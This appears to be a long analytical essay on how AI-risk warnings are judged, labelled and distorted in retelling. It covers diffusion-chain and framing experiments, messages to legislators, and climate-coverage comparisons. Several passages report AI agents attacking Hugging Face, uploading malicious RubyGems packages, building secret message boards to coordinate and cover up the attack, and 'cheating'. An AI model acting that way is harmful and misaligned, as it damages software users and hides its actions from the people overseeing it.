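A chief executive's warning is weak evidence either way, because both a worried executive and a cynical one might give it. A warner's financial sacrifice is more informative, because people rarely give up large sums to promote a former employer. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and, according to Alexander, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him 2 million dollars in shares. Coxon also left unvested shares behind.

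People who leave a company may still have incentives to raise alarm. Grady and Castro note that Yudkowsky's institute received nearly $15 million in grants between 2016 and 2020, and that alarm can sell books. More importantly, making a sacrifice to warn others shows only that a person is sincere. This is evidence against the view that the warnings are marketing, but not against the view that they are panic, because sincere people can be wrong.

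Another test is whether companies say the same thing in private as in public. In 2017, OpenAI's policy adviser Page Hedley gave its executives a presentation on how the company might avert a "catastrophic" arms race. By Hedley's account in the *New Yorker*, which Alexander quotes, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. People inside OpenAI had both genuine fears and commercial ambitions.

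In the prospectus for its stock market listing, published in October 2026, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and adds that people within the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Amodei has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, so the company has not been frightening the public while reassuring its shareholders.

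Anthropic's prospectus is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, because companies have legal reasons to disclose too many risks rather than too few. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in the risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Much of the section covers ordinary matters such as computing contracts.

How companies handle bad news may be more revealing. If danger were good advertising, they should be keen to publicise it. OpenAI itself announced the Hugging Face attack. But when outside researchers found that its agents had also uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a widely used store of software code, OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign" (Futrelle, 2026, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*).

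Futrelle also describes a 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack, written by independent researchers whom OpenAI had brought in. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had built secret message boards and used them to coordinate the attack and an attempted cover-up. This evidence bears on the claim that AI warnings are panic, because it concerns the technology rather than the motives of the people describing it. In 2023, Grady and Castro had dismissed the idea of "A.I. agents" producing disinformation without a human behind them. The agents in 2026 carried out an attack instead, but they did so without step-by-step human direction.

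Checking forecasts should also help, though less than one might expect. Suppose AI has not killed everyone after ten years. A sceptic who gave extinction no chance would have been certain of this outcome, and someone who gave it a 10 percent chance, close to Hubinger's figure, would have thought it 90 percent likely. The outcome is therefore only weak evidence for the sceptic's view, with a likelihood ratio of 10 to 9.

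Forecasts with short deadlines are more informative. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who saw perhaps a 20 percent chance that problems with misaligned AI would disrupt ordinary life within a year. If he repeated this forecast for five years and nothing happened, the evidence would favour, by about 3 to 1, a sceptic who had ruled out disruption, since Shlegeris's forecasts gave five quiet years a probability of about 0.33 (0.8 to the fifth power). Forecasts of the steps that might lead to extinction are better still. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an AI system that can match the staff of an AI laboratory sometime in 2027, and publishes revisions as its view changes. If no such system appeared by then, the group could still be right about extinction, but its account of how extinction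 might come about would be less credible.

### The label "doomer"

Many people now called AI doomers first described themselves as advocates of "AI safety". According to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, groups worried about harms smaller than extinction took over that name. One commenter objected that treating the doomers as a single movement was itself a rhetorical move.

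In 2023, Grady and Castro called Yudkowsky an "AI doomer" in a paragraph about how lucrative alarm can be. By November 2026, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker was distinguishing "AI safety" from "AI doom" in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). "AI safety", the name the worried group had first chosen, now referred to the respectable side of that distinction.

The word "doomer" hides how likely a person thinks catastrophe is. It can describe both Kokotajlo, who puts the chance at about 80 percent, and someone who puts it at 10 percent and expects humanity to survive. It also shifts attention to the speaker's character. In August 2025, The Spectator introduced Yudkowsky, "one of the most prominent doomers", as a "combative autodidact" who writes Harry Potter fan fiction. It also called the habit of giving a probability of doom "pseudo-scientific", though people who warn without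 giving a number can be dismissed as vague.

Defenders of the warnings also attack their opponents' character. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander accused Pinker of "dishonorable" public writing.

Wennerberg thinks people who warn about AI are partly to blame for how their warnings are received. Hubinger announced a possible extinction in the tone of a fun fact, with an exclamation mark, while Shlegeris obscured a similar risk with dry qualifiers. When Wennerberg asked at a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx why campaigners against extinction and protesters against data centres have so little in common, the audience laughed. One anecdote from a sympathetic crowd cannot show how much the label reduces a speaker's credibility, but it does suggest that hedging alone will not protect a speaker from the label.

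### Hype from researchers

Researchers also exaggerate AI's promise, which gets much less attention in arguments over doomers. Thais defines AI hype as claims about a system's performance or abilities that lack proper empirical or theoretical support, and traces much of it to research practices. Researchers test systems on artificial benchmarks and then present the scores as evidence of general abilities. They often leave out the uncertainty of a system's predictions, which other sciences treat as essential. Private investment in AI was 18 times higher in 2022 than in 2013, and investors who want quick returns reward people who exaggerate novelty and play down safety problems.

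Researchers' choice of words adds to the hype. DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, called it "superhuman" and said it worked "without human knowledge", although people who understood the game had designed it. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that such human-like terms help produce the misperceptions that hype depends on. According to Luccioni and LaCroix, researchers benefit from a word's everyday associations and, if challenged, can say they meant only the narrow technical sense.

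## Experiments on retelling and framing

Experimenters can test how retelling or reframing a warning affects its audience, because they decide who hears which message. Some have had people pass a warning from one to the next and recorded what was left at the end. Others have shown people different headlines about AI. Two researchers at Purdue University emailed every state legislator in the United States.

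### Passing a risk along a chain

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described the basic method in 1932. He had British participants pass a Native American story from person to person, and they gradually changed it to fit their own culture. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) used such chains to test the social amplification framework, which they thought researchers had rarely examined empirically. Their topic was triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety was disputed.

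In April 2013 the team ran 15 chains in Germany with 152 people in all. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan's benefits and harms, then discussed the subject with the second person for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to the third, and so on. Only the first person saw the articles. The team transcribed the conversations, identified 61 pieces of information in them and tracked each one down the chain.

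In the chain the team describes in most detail, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the second person and three reached the end, all of them distorted. Participants also added seven pieces, two of which survived. Across the 15 chains, a piece of information was most likely to disappear in the first two positions. After that, about 20 percent disappeared at each step, whether personal anecdotes or findings about side effects. The chains also drifted to different topics, with one ending on Greenpeace protests and another on breast-feeding.

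The tone of the messages changed in a more regular way. Coders marked each sentence as negative about triclosan, positive or neutral, and the team fitted a curve to the share that remained at each position *p*:

share remaining = *p*^(−*e*)

The exponent *e* was 0.62 for negative statements and 0.96 for positive ones. On these curves, about a quarter of the negative statements (10^(−0.62) ≈ 0.24) and a ninth of the positive ones (10^(−0.96) ≈ 0.11) were left at the tenth position. The reassuring parts of an AI warning are often its hedges, such as the judgement by Bengio and colleagues that the systems of 2025 could not bring about loss of control. If AI warnings behave like messages about triclosan, those hedges would disappear first.

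Not everyone made the message more alarming. Participants who thought triclosan dangerous tended to drop the reassuring statements, and those who thought it safe tended to drop the alarming ones, though the correlation was modest (0.25). Listeners in turn moved towards the tone of what they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues described this with a simple equation, in which a person's view of the risk runs from 0 to 1:

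new view = old view + *s* × (share of negative statements heard − old view)

They estimated *s* at 0.45, so someone who starts at 0.4 and hears a message that is 80 percent negative would move to 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.58 and then slant their own version of the message accordingly. In computer simulations of this process, a neutral message that entered a chain of worried people soon turned alarming. In the long run, the message had no effect on their views because they had rewritten it to match what they already believed.

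None of the experiment's participants knew anything about triclosan beforehand, so the "before" questionnaire asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics in general. Part of the measured change in opinion may therefore reflect the difference between the two questions. The participants also received a flat fee of 15 euros, with no reward for accuracy, whereas a reporter who misreports a warning may have to print a correction.

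### Dread, and a correction halfway

In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) asked whether accounts of frightening hazards change more in retelling than accounts of ordinary ones. They used nuclear energy as the dreaded topic and food additives as the ordinary one. Psychologists call a hazard a *dread risk* when people see it as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. An AI system that nobody can stop would fit this definition at least as well as a nuclear reactor does.

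They recruited 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, through the universities of Warwick and Luxembourg, and formed 14 chains, seven for each topic. The first person in each chain read four articles covering the topic's dangers and advantages and wrote a message for the second, who wrote one for the third, and so on. At the sixth position each chain split in two. In one branch the sixth person received only the fifth person's message. In the other, the sixth person also received the original articles, which is roughly the position of a legislator who has heard a warning fifth-hand and then gets the report itself.

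On average, 74 percent of the evaluative statements in the nuclear chains were negative, compared with 65 percent in the food additive chains. The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the others, and Jagiello and Hills concluded that dreaded topics turn negative faster. Their figures support this only weakly, because a direct comparison of the two trends found no significant difference. The safer conclusion is that messages about nuclear energy were more negative overall.

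Rereading the articles made the retellings more accurate. The sixth person distorted 20 percent of statements after rereading, compared with 61 percent without it, and also added far more new information. But the tone hardly recovered. In the nuclear chains, messages from people who had reread the balanced articles were still significantly more negative than those at the start, and not significantly less negative than messages from people who had not reread them. Jagiello and Hills call the renewed exposure "ineffectual in reducing bias". But with only seven nuclear chains, they could easily have missed a moderate improvement, and cutting factual distortion by two-thirds is itself a considerable success. A legislator who needs to know under what conditions an AI system could escape control would benefit from a correction even if it left them just as worried.

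People who knew more about the topic beforehand changed their minds less. Their messages were also less negative, though this was clear only for food additives. Participants overall rated the danger about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale after taking part. Jagiello and Hills acknowledge that both topics were already familiar, so participants had probably absorbed other people's retellings long before. They suggest repeating the experiment with invented hazards.

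### How many hedges would survive?

Neither team counted hedges separately, but their loss rates give a rough idea of what repeated retelling could do to a warning. The following calculation is an illustration, not a finding. Suppose each retelling keeps a given hedge with probability 0.7, regardless of what happened before. After five retellings the chance that the hedge is still there is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

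so about 17 percent of hedges would survive. The table compares this with the two experiments. It uses the steady loss of 20 percent per step that Moussaïd and colleagues found later in their chains, and the 37 percent loss that Jagiello and Hills found for nuclear energy.

| Chance that one retelling keeps a statement | After 1 retelling | After 2 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (triclosan, later steps) | 80% | 64% | 33% |
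| 0.70 (illustration) | 70% | 49% | 17% |
| 0.63 (nuclear energy) | 63% | 40% | 10% |

If each of a warning's four hedges has a 17 percent chance of surviving five retellings, the chance of losing all four is 0.83⁴, or a little under one half. The chance of keeping all four is less than one in a thousand. These figures assume that people drop each hedge independently. Someone in a hurry probably drops several at once, which would make both losing all four and keeping all four more likely.

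The biggest uncertainty is how many steps separate the public from the expert. A newspaper reader may be only two steps away, through a press release and a reporter, and even at the nuclear rate 40 percent of the hedges survive two steps. Reporters can also look up the original, which nobody in the triclosan chains could do. But a voter who hears about the story from a friend who saw a clip of someone discussing it is much further away. So the public could end up with a distorted version of the warning even if the journalist was fairly accurate.

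### Extinction headlines and present harms

Chain experiments show what happens to a message, but they don't show much about which messages matter to an audience. A common complaint in AI policy is that extinction stories distract people from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 on 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform that pays research participants. One experiment was partly in Britain, and the rest were in the United States.

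The researchers divided participants at random into four groups. One saw five headlines with opening lines about AI as a catastrophic threat, another saw five about present harms such as bias, and a third saw five about benefits. The fourth, a control group, saw none. To keep differences in style from affecting the results, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

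The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising their ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is about the same as one reader in four moving up a step. Ratings of present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by an amount in the third that was too small to distinguish from chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, those ratings should have fallen.

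One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who saw extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance after the same adjustment. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Even if none of the effects were real, three or four would be expected to pass a conventional significance threshold by chance, so one stray result is not surprising. Their article fairly summarises the findings as no "consistent evidence" of distraction, but its title omits that qualification.

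In every group, participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally. The University of Zurich's press release about the experiments, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, leaves out the impact finding, although it fits the case some experts make for taking extinction seriously.

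*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the idea that reading about extinction distracts individuals from problems such as bias. It adds that a parliamentary committee with time for only one hearing may still be distracted, and leaves open whether extinction stories affect official agendas, research funding or regulators' attention. A survey experiment cannot settle that, because respondents can worry about everything without having to choose between risks.

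The experiments also compared topics, not degrees of accuracy. None gave some participants a hedged warning and others a caricature of it, so they provide evidence about framing but not about distortion.

### Longer texts

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger exposure than headlines in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, giving people several pages to read and checking that they had understood them. They recruited Americans through Prolific between January and May 2026 and analysed 815 responses. They mainly wanted to test the common complaint that human-like language about AI misleads the public, which Tucker and colleagues made when they objected to the UN panel's statement that agents had "cheated". Most participants read neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, in versions that either described the systems in human-like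 terms or avoided such terms.

The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues compared the explanations using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the last. The study tested a single reading session, and years of hearing that AI "thinks" and "wants" could have a larger effect.

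A separate group of 97 people read what the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet, which contained unedited excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and large-scale harms. One passage compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards these readers took a less positive view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of about 37). Many AI bills require safety testing, and a person who becomes convinced that AI is dangerous and that tests do not work may have little reason to support such a bill.

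Still, the result on testing is shaky. Hou and colleagues used different questions about testing before and after the reading, and did not vary their order, so the second set may have drawn more sceptical answers regardless of the reading. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times. The study was inconclusive on whether the packet changed people's views on humans losing control of AI, even though the packet was about catastrophic risk.

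A live event can shift people's views much further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the probability of catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose to 70 percent. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. This agrees with Jagiello and Hills's finding that knowledge makes people's views harder to change.

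But the survey had no comparison group, and the audience was self-selected. Nate Soares, who wrote up the survey with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, also co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book the event was about.

### Testing messages for a campaign

Campaigners want to know what to say to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages for this purpose in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. The researchers, who work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, accept that AI could cause human extinction and want policies to prevent it. They think legislators will not act against the technology industry unless the public demands it, and they say openly that they ran the test to learn how to create that demand.

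The test used *maximum difference scaling*. The team wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages and asked which was the most and which the least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, and its score depends on how often people picked it as most compelling rather than least.

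Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Inequality and mental health did worse, although most of the poor result on mental health came from one badly received message about a chatbot therapist. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. It ranked as high as fourth only among 18- to 24-year-olds.

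Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three ideas from psychology: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with issues that affect their own lives. They say they have not tested these explanations on AI, and the first fits their data poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are also about mass death, yet they did better. Messages about children did very well at a time when news about children and AI was largely about suicides. The third explanation, personal relevance, seems more plausible.

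The method also limits what anyone can conclude. It ranks messages against one another, so a theme can come last and still persuade people. The test didn't measure actions, such as signing a petition. And three sentences are a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction, so a better-written message might have scored higher.

The political advice that follows from the test is to begin with jobs and children and rely on the resulting laws to cover catastrophic risks too. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that independent audits or testing before release, introduced in response to suicides linked to chatbots, could also catch more dangerous failures. They concede that the campaign might get no further than age limits for chatbots. Campaigners could follow this advice without misquoting any expert, but the public would hear less about the risk that worries the campaigners most.

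Events since then may have changed how people respond to warnings about AI. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI. Messages worked with all of them when they started with present problems, such as jobs and data centres, then moved to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, then to future catastrophe, and finally to what government should do. This sequence includes extinction, but only after an event that has already happened. Focus groups are small, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the order mattered or whether the summer's news had made the subject more believable.

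The wording of a policy question can affect how much support a poll finds. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours regulation of advanced AI. Most of the poll's policy questions made respondents choose between an option and the strongest objection to it, and several appeared in more than one framing. The institute reported that support for oversight ranged from 59 percent in the least favourable framing to 78 percent in the most favourable, a gap much larger than the poll's 4.2-point margin of error. But the lowest figure was for national-security testing of the most capable models, which is a specific proposal as well as a framing, so wording alone may not explain all 19 points.

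### Emails to 7,300 legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe an experiment on legislators, whereas most participants in the other experiments are members of the public. In late 2021, with a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States an invitation to a webinar on AI.

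Schiff and Schiff randomly assigned six versions of the email. Some told a story, such as the growing competition between the United States and China, or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral facts with fact sheets. A control version gave only background on the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they stressed economic and geopolitical competition or ethics. Schiff and Schiff then counted who clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it.

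The journal article *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that emails with expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28 percent compared with a control email, and emails with stories raised it by 34 percent. The two kinds of email were about equally effective, as were the ethical and economic frames. Engagement was higher in states with better-resourced legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy.

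The percentages are relative. If 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the control email (an invented figure), a 34 percent increase would bring that to about 13. Schiff and Schiff describe the stories as "just as persuasive as expert information", but they measured attention rather than persuasion, by counting clicks that assistants may have made. An email about a wrongful arrest might even draw clicks from legislators who already opposed regulation and wanted to see the other side's argument.

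Later experiments in other fields had mixed results. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* covers five randomised trials on substance use, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails. Personal stories seemed to have an advantage over information alone, but the recipients were legislators whom the team had already identified as champions of the issue. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a trial with 1,654 parents, letters from an imagined future person raised support for climate policies and willingness to donate no more than a factual climate report did. Stories do not reliably work better than facts, and there is little reason to think that legislators will ignore a sober briefing on AI.

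As far as the published examples show, none of the emails mentioned extinction. Schiff and Schiff sent them in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, when a legislator had probably never heard a colleague describe a warning about AI as hype or call the person giving it a doomer.

### Why a survey effect may not reach a vote

Most of these experiments measured opinions minutes after people had read something, and none of the AI experiments measured them again weeks later. Longer experiments on political persuasion give reason for caution. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026) reports a field experiment and cites an analysis of 49 field experiments that found campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections.

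Another problem is that survey participants are paid to read the text, and Hou and colleagues excluded those who failed a comprehension test. Outside the laboratory, most people scroll past, and those who stop to read may see a rebuttal next. Suppose a frame raises support for a bill by 8 percentage points among those who read it, a quarter of voters read it, and half of the effect fades by the time of the vote. Overall support would then be one point higher (8 × 0.25 × 0.5).

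A one-point difference would rarely matter, because AI regulation already has broad support. Even the least popular framing in the AI Policy Institute's poll had a clear majority. But in Trippenbach and colleagues' June 2025 surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents placed AI well below war, climate change and unemployment among the problems they considered important. A legislator can safely ignore a majority that cares more about something else. An experiment that measures only support would miss a frame's effect on how much people care, which may be more politically useful.

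*Setting the Agenda for AI*, Daniel Schiff's dissertation on American AI policy, concludes that experts mainly drive the agenda, despite many calls for public participation. If that is still true, the retelling that matters most happens among officials, lobbyists and legislative staff. No chain experiment has tested people like these on an AI warning. They know more than students, which should make them harder to sway, judging by Jagiello and Hills's evidence, but they also have stronger reasons to slant what they pass on.

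The best design for studying votes comes from work on ordinary legislation. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) reports an experiment in the legislature of an unnamed Southern state. Adam Zelizer explains in the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each of about 75 legislators four of them, chosen at random. He could then compare each legislator's position on the briefed bills with their position on the other twelve. Researchers could study AI warnings the same way by giving some legislators the full warning and others a shortened version, then seeing who sponsors a related bill.

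Even that result might not hold for long. Schiff and Schiff found in 2021 that legislators of both parties responded alike to ethical and economic frames. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that AI had still not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies, and they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why. *How new issues become polarized* examines how long the early bipartisanship can last, using a survey of 129 state legislators and debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Once people see a technology through their group's values, more information can drive them further apart, as Kahan and colleagues found for nanotechnology. A frame that works on both parties in an experiment could become one party's slogan by the time legislators debate a bill.

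## Climate change: false balance, cautious scientists and the 12-year deadline

Researchers have compared newspaper coverage of climate change with the science from 1988 onwards, a much longer record than the experiments on AI warnings provide. The coverage is also easier to judge because experts largely agree about the cause. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies in which 97 percent of the relevant scientists agreed that humans contribute to climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that reviews the research every few years, publishes its conclusions, so anyone can compare a news story with them. American newspapers weakened the scientists' message in the 1990s, while headline writers and campaigners sharpened it into a slogan in 2018.

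### Two sides to every story

Reporters who lack the time or training to check a scientific claim can protect themselves by quoting somebody on each side. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) tested whether this habit had misled readers about global warming. The study sampled 636 of the 3,543 news stories it found from 1988 to 2002 in four leading papers (the Wall Street Journal, Los Angeles Times, New York Times and Washington Post). In the sample, 340 stories dealt with whether people were causing the warming. The study classed 52.6 percent of these as balanced, meaning they gave roughly equal attention to human influence and to the view that natural fluctuations could explain everything.

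This is the standard example of false balance, but the percentage excludes stories that never discussed causes. The balanced stories make up 28 percent of the whole sample.

Boykoff and Boykoff also looked at 367 stories about how to respond to climate change, and found that 78 percent gave similar attention to cautious, voluntary measures and to urgent, compulsory ones. They counted this as bias too, because they thought scientists agreed that compulsory action was necessary. The blog post *Boykoff Revisited* (Inkstain, 2008) accepts that newspapers had a false balance problem, but objects that the study confuses what the science shows with what people ought to do about it. The objection is a good one, because part of the evidence for the supposed consensus on action was a treaty that governments had signed. A reporter who gives both sides of an argument about compulsory limits is reporting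 a political dispute, so only the 52.6 percent figure measures distortion of what scientists had found.

In 1988 and 1989 most stories stressed human influence, much as scientists did. Coverage shifted to balance in 1990, after which the gap between newspapers and scientists was statistically significant in every year. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the shift to the growing politicisation of the issue and to a small group of sceptical spokespeople who had become regular sources. Some of this scepticism was organised. In a draft plan leaked in 1998, a group of oil companies, trade associations and conservative research organisations proposed to recruit sympathetic scientists, train them in public relations and spend 600,000 dollars on media work. They would measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

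McAllister and colleagues repeated the study using 17 newspapers in Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States from 2005 to 2019. They sampled 4,856 articles, of which 2,662 were relevant to the causes of climate change.

| How the article treated human influence | Four US papers, 1988–2002 | 17 papers in five countries, 2005–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Stressed it or took it for granted | 41.2% | 90.1% |
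| Balanced it against natural causes | 52.6% | 5.6% |
| Doubted or dismissed it | 6.2% | 4.2% |

The columns are not strictly comparable. The later sample leaves out the Wall Street Journal and the Los Angeles Times, and an article could count as accurate just by taking human influence for granted, as a report on a senator's plans for a climate bill did. But the later sample also includes letters and editorials, which should have lowered its accuracy, and the change is far too big for differences in method to explain. In the New York Times, which is in both samples, the share of balanced articles fell to 6.9 percent.

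Scholars were slow to notice the change. McAllister and colleagues counted 808 citations of the 2004 study since 2016, many of which presented it as evidence of a continuing problem. The researchers who repeated the finding left out the period it covered, a kind of omission they study in journalists' work.

The improvement was uneven. Three right-leaning papers, Canada's National Post, Sydney's Daily Telegraph and Britain's Daily Mail, were accurate in 71 to 73 percent of their articles, compared with 97 percent for the Toronto Star. Bohr (2020), in *Reporting on climate change*, used software to compare 52 American newspapers and found that political orientation and circulation both affected which topics and frames a newspaper favoured. Newspapers that are accurate about causes can still favour one side. Wetts, whose work McAllister and colleagues review, found that press releases opposing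 climate action received about twice as much coverage in three national papers as those supporting it.

Pielke, in *Climate Journalism is Broken*, argues that the campaign against false balance went too far, driving legitimate disagreement out of the news along with climate denial and leaving only voices that suit the preferred story. His example is an unreviewed 2021 paper that called a Pacific Northwest heatwave virtually impossible without climate change and received eight times the coverage of the previous year's most reported peer-reviewed paper. One case cannot establish a general bias, but it fits his argument, since editors who have learned to distrust "the other side" may also stop seeking second opinions on striking claims.

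These percentages don't measure the amount of media coverage of climate change, which fell by 14 percent in 2025, the third warmest year on record, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026). When coverage falls, a warning can reach fewer people even if every story about it is accurate.

### Scientists who err towards caution

Some scientists think their colleagues weaken warnings before any journalist is involved. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, call this "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one because their profession values restraint and distrusts emotion.

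Their main evidence is a comparison of IPCC projections with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank much faster than the models had simulated. None of the IPCC's projections included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although frozen ground holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

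Temperature projections were not consistently too low. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming than followed, and the next three were roughly in line with observations. The underestimates were mostly of changes in ice and sea level, where the physics was least understood, so gaps in knowledge may explain them as much as scientists' caution does. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on only a few studies and that other explanations are possible. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, several climate scientists who reviewed the op-ed rejected a stronger version of the claim. One of them, Alexis Berg of Harvard, wrote that scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

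The collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet could raise the sea by three to six metres over centuries or millennia. By 2007, satellites and field teams had seen parts of it changing faster than the models allowed. The IPCC had no reliable way to project this, so it assumed that the ice would keep flowing at about its current rate, said so in a caveat, and published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres of sea level rise by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. Anyone who repeated the IPCC's range without the caveat made the danger look smaller. Dropping a caveat can therefore make a warning less alarming, when the caveat describes a danger that the headline figure leaves out.

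Brysse and colleagues describe an episode that suggests why scientists might fear raising a false alarm more than missing a real threat. In February 1992, NASA scientists found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic and warned that a major ozone hole could open that spring. The late winter turned out warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused the agency of crying wolf to serve an environmental agenda. A NASA spokesman said there would be no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell". In 2011 an Arctic ozone hole did form, comparable to some of those over Antarctica.

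NASA had written that the event "could" happen, so the fact that it didn't happen does not prove the forecast was bad. Critics treated the warning as a prediction anyway, and NASA's scientists concluded that hedging had not protected them. Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough. They also interviewed ozone and ice researchers, including Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole. He suggested that scientists who wrote recent IPCC reports privately expected worse outcomes than they published.

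Understatement may be worse where governments can influence the wording. Officials from every country approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and in 2022 Saudi Arabia weakened a passage on phasing out fossil fuels, according to Dialogue Earth's *Now or never to keep within 1.5C, reports IPCC*.

### Borrowed doubt

Brysse and colleagues put most of the weight on scientists' own values. Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues (2015), in *Seepage*, put more on their opponents. They argue that contrarian claims can influence scientists who know the claims are false and are busy rebutting them. They propose three psychological mechanisms:

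- Stereotype threat is the fear of confirming a bad image of one's group. A scientist whom critics expect to be an alarmist may tone a finding down.
- In pluralistic ignorance, a loud minority leads people to believe that their own view is less widely shared than it is.
- The third-person effect is the belief that propaganda works on other people but not on oneself, which leaves a person off guard.

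The test case is the "pause" in global warming. From 1998, an exceptionally hot year, average surface temperatures rose more slowly for about 15 years, and contrarians claimed that warming had stopped. Climate scientists then published many papers on the "pause" or "hiatus", and the IPCC adopted the term "hiatus" over objections from the German government. Yet in the 15 years up to 2007, warming had exceeded the long-term trend by more than it fell short during the pause, and this had drawn no comparable attention. Some papers on the pause opened by calling it a puzzle that temperatures had not risen along with greenhouse gases, although climatologists had long known that the two do not rise in step.

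Richard Betts of the British Met Office replied that scientists had good reasons to study short-term variability and that none of them thought the pause threatened the theory of greenhouse warming. Lewandowsky, in *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*, largely concedes the second point, since the papers all concluded that warming continued. His complaint is about how they framed the question. The evidence supports that claim better than the larger claim that denial changed the science. Scientists did use their opponents' word, "pause", but the evidence cannot show that they did so because of pressure. Governments had also begun to ask for forecasts a decade ahead, which gave scientists another reason to explain a slowdown. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler did say that attacks on him probably made him "water down" his public statements, which is direct testimony, though from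 one person.

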